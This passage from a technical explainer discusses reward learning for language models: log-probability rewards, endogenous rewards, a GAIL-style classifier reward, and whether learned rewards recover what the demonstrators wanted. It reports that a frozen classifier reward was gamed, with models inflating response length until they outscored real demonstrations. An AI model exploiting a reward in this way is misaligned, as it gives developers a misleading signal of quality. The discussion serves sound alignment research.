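They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations from the Open-Orca dataset, then continued training on the same prompts. GPT-4o compared each resulting model with the fine-tuned model it started from. The table shows win rates averaged over three benchmarks, where 50% means no improvement. SPIN and GSIL are earlier methods that also use only demonstrations and the model's own text.

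| Method | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reward, given token by token | 61.9% | 57.4% | 60.3% | 64.1% |
| Same total reward, given at the end | 59.7% | 54.8% | 47.9% | 62.7% |
| GSIL | 58.6% | 55.2% | 56.0% | 59.4% |
| SPIN | 53.8% | 54.8% | 55.4% | 57.3% |
| log π_SFT alone as the reward | 47.4% | 45.7% | 42.5% | 49.2% |

The log-policy reward, shown in the bottom row, made every model worse on average. A token's log-probability is never positive, so each extra token lowers the total, and training pushes the model to stop early. In the softmax model, the entropy bonus cancels this decrease on average, but training on the reward alone removes the bonus. Subtracting the halfway copy's log-probability removes most of the penalty for length.

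The top two rows use rewards that differ only in timing. In theory, both update the model in the same direction on average, because the reward already earned at any point cannot depend on the next token. Giving the reward token by token only makes the updates less noisy. The large difference for Mistral is therefore a reason to prefer one reward over the other for training, but it is not evidence about which tokens carry the demonstrators' reward.

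Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, compute a reward, which they call endogenous, from a model's logits without the halfway copy. They tested it on RM-Bench, where the task is to pick the better of two responses. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the endogenous reward was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best of four models trained on preference data and 64.6% for the best method that prompted Qwen for a judgement. It beat that trained model only on chat questions, by 84.7% to 69.5%, and did slightly worse on maths, code and safety.

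The score in this test differed slightly from the one in the theory. Li, Xu and colleagues multiplied each token's reward by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks by 7% per token, down to a floor of 0.03, so the opening of a response counted most. With these weights, the values of the partial texts no longer cancel, so the score depends on constants in the logits that next-token training leaves undetermined.

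They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own endogenous reward, and its average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. They compared it only with the model before this training, so the experiment does not show how much another reward would have helped. In their printed example, the original model drifted into writing Python code, while the trained one gave a short, clear solution.

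It may seem strange that a model can improve by learning from its own probabilities. If the reward is log π(y|x) and the penalty for leaving the original model has weight β, the best new policy is proportional to

π(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature (halving it if β is 1), so likely responses become more likely. That helps when a model's unlikely responses are mostly mistakes, but if they are different and equally good ways to answer, it only removes variety. Li, Xu and colleagues warn that it could also amplify biases from the training text.

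### A reward that must keep changing

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, compute the reward from eight named features of each response, so that a person can inspect it. The features include the response's length, its topics, and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. They apply GAIL to whole responses, training a classifier to separate demonstrations from the model's own responses using these features, their squares and their products. The reward is the log of the classifier's estimated probability that a response is a demonstration.

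GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. The model being trained was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and another language model compared each trained version with the original. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model won 79.0% of the comparisons that were not ties. Adding the learned reward raised this to 85.8%, and adding DPO raised it to 82.0%. Training directly on the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings lowered it to 73.8%, so the classifier had learned something useful about how the demonstrations combined the features. Without fine-tuning first, the model trained on the learned reward won only 72.1%.

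These gains required refitting the classifier as the model changed. When Wiliński and colleagues fitted it once and froze it, the win rate was 58.1%. The frozen reward favoured longer responses, and the average length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier usually rated the model's responses as more like demonstrations than the actual demonstrations. With refitting, the average length stayed near 648 tokens.

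A frozen score of this kind describes how the demonstrations differed from one model's output at one moment. If the model's responses are too short, longer ones score better, but the score may keep rising even after they are long enough. Refitting corrects this by changing the reward, so the successful run does not produce one fixed reward that we could attribute to the demonstrators. Leaving length out of the features also solved the problem, with win rates of 83.7% using a frozen classifier and 84.6% using refitting.

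### Are these the demonstrators' rewards?

If training on a reward improves a model's responses, the reward is a useful training signal, but the improvement is weak evidence of what the demonstrators wanted. A reward can also improve a model by reducing rambling or making its updates less noisy. In *Beyond Imitation* and in Wiliński and colleagues' study, language models wrote the demonstrations, so the methods had no human demonstrator's reward to recover.

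Li, Xu and colleagues state that nobody can approximate the true reward even with full knowledge of the expert policy, because many rewards produce the same policy. They do prove a limit on the error in comparing two responses to the same prompt. If no token's log-probability is wrong by more than ε and each response has H tokens, the predicted probability of preferring one to the other is wrong by at most Hε/2. This limit is loose for long text. With 100 tokens and an ε of 0.01, it allows an error of 50 percentage points.

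The proof also assumes that the demonstrators follow the softmax rule. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists near-optimal expert demonstrations among the conditions for the result. Pretraining text is unlikely to meet this condition, because it comes from many writers with different aims.

Theorem 2 of *Beyond Imitation* bounds the error in the reward by the error in the policy, but its assumptions keep it from guaranteeing anything about the demonstrators' reward. The proof assumes both a strongly convex penalty on the reward, such as the sum of its squares, and an exact match between the learner and the expert at the solution. When the two match exactly, they earn the same under every reward, so the penalty alone determines which reward is best. With a squared penalty, that reward is zero for every token, regardless of what the demonstrators wrote.

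The reward that Li, Vu and colleagues use in practice has a different problem. By the reference-model formula, it would be the demonstrators' reward, up to shaping and scale, if the demonstrators had started from the halfway copy and improved on it, but none did. Saving the copy earlier or later gives a different reward, and Li, Vu and colleagues chose the halfway point because it led to the best win rates. They describe the result as a measure of the competence gained during the rest of fine-tuning, which is more accurate than calling it the demonstrators' reward.

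A direct test requires knowing the true reward. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used models already trained to maximise a known reward while staying close to a reference model. For each prompt, it mixed one response from the trained model with several from the reference, and fitted a reward to identify the trained model's response. The prompt constant cancels here too. The recovered rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true ones in every configuration. New models trained on the recovered rewards won close to half of their comparisons with the original trained models. The correlation is more informative than this win rate, which any reward that matches the behaviour should achieve.

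This is good evidence that the method can recover much of what a developer trained a model to do. The softmax formula was a reasonable assumption there because the training objective leads to it. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can explain the same policy. They aim for one that explains the change in behaviour rather than the exact original reward.

Human writers have no such objective. Suppose they are equally happy to give either of two answers, but there is one natural way to phrase the first and 20 equally good ways to phrase the second. Each phrasing of the second answer is then 20 times less likely than the first answer, a log-probability gap of about 3, the same as between −12 and −15. Under the softmax model, this gap would reflect a preference, and the writers would choose the first answer 95% of the time when shown it beside one phrasing of the second. In fact,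 they would choose it about half the time. Asking the writers to make such comparisons would therefore test whether the recovered reward differences match their preferences. RM-Bench is a weaker test because its preferred answers do not come from the people who wrote the model's training text.
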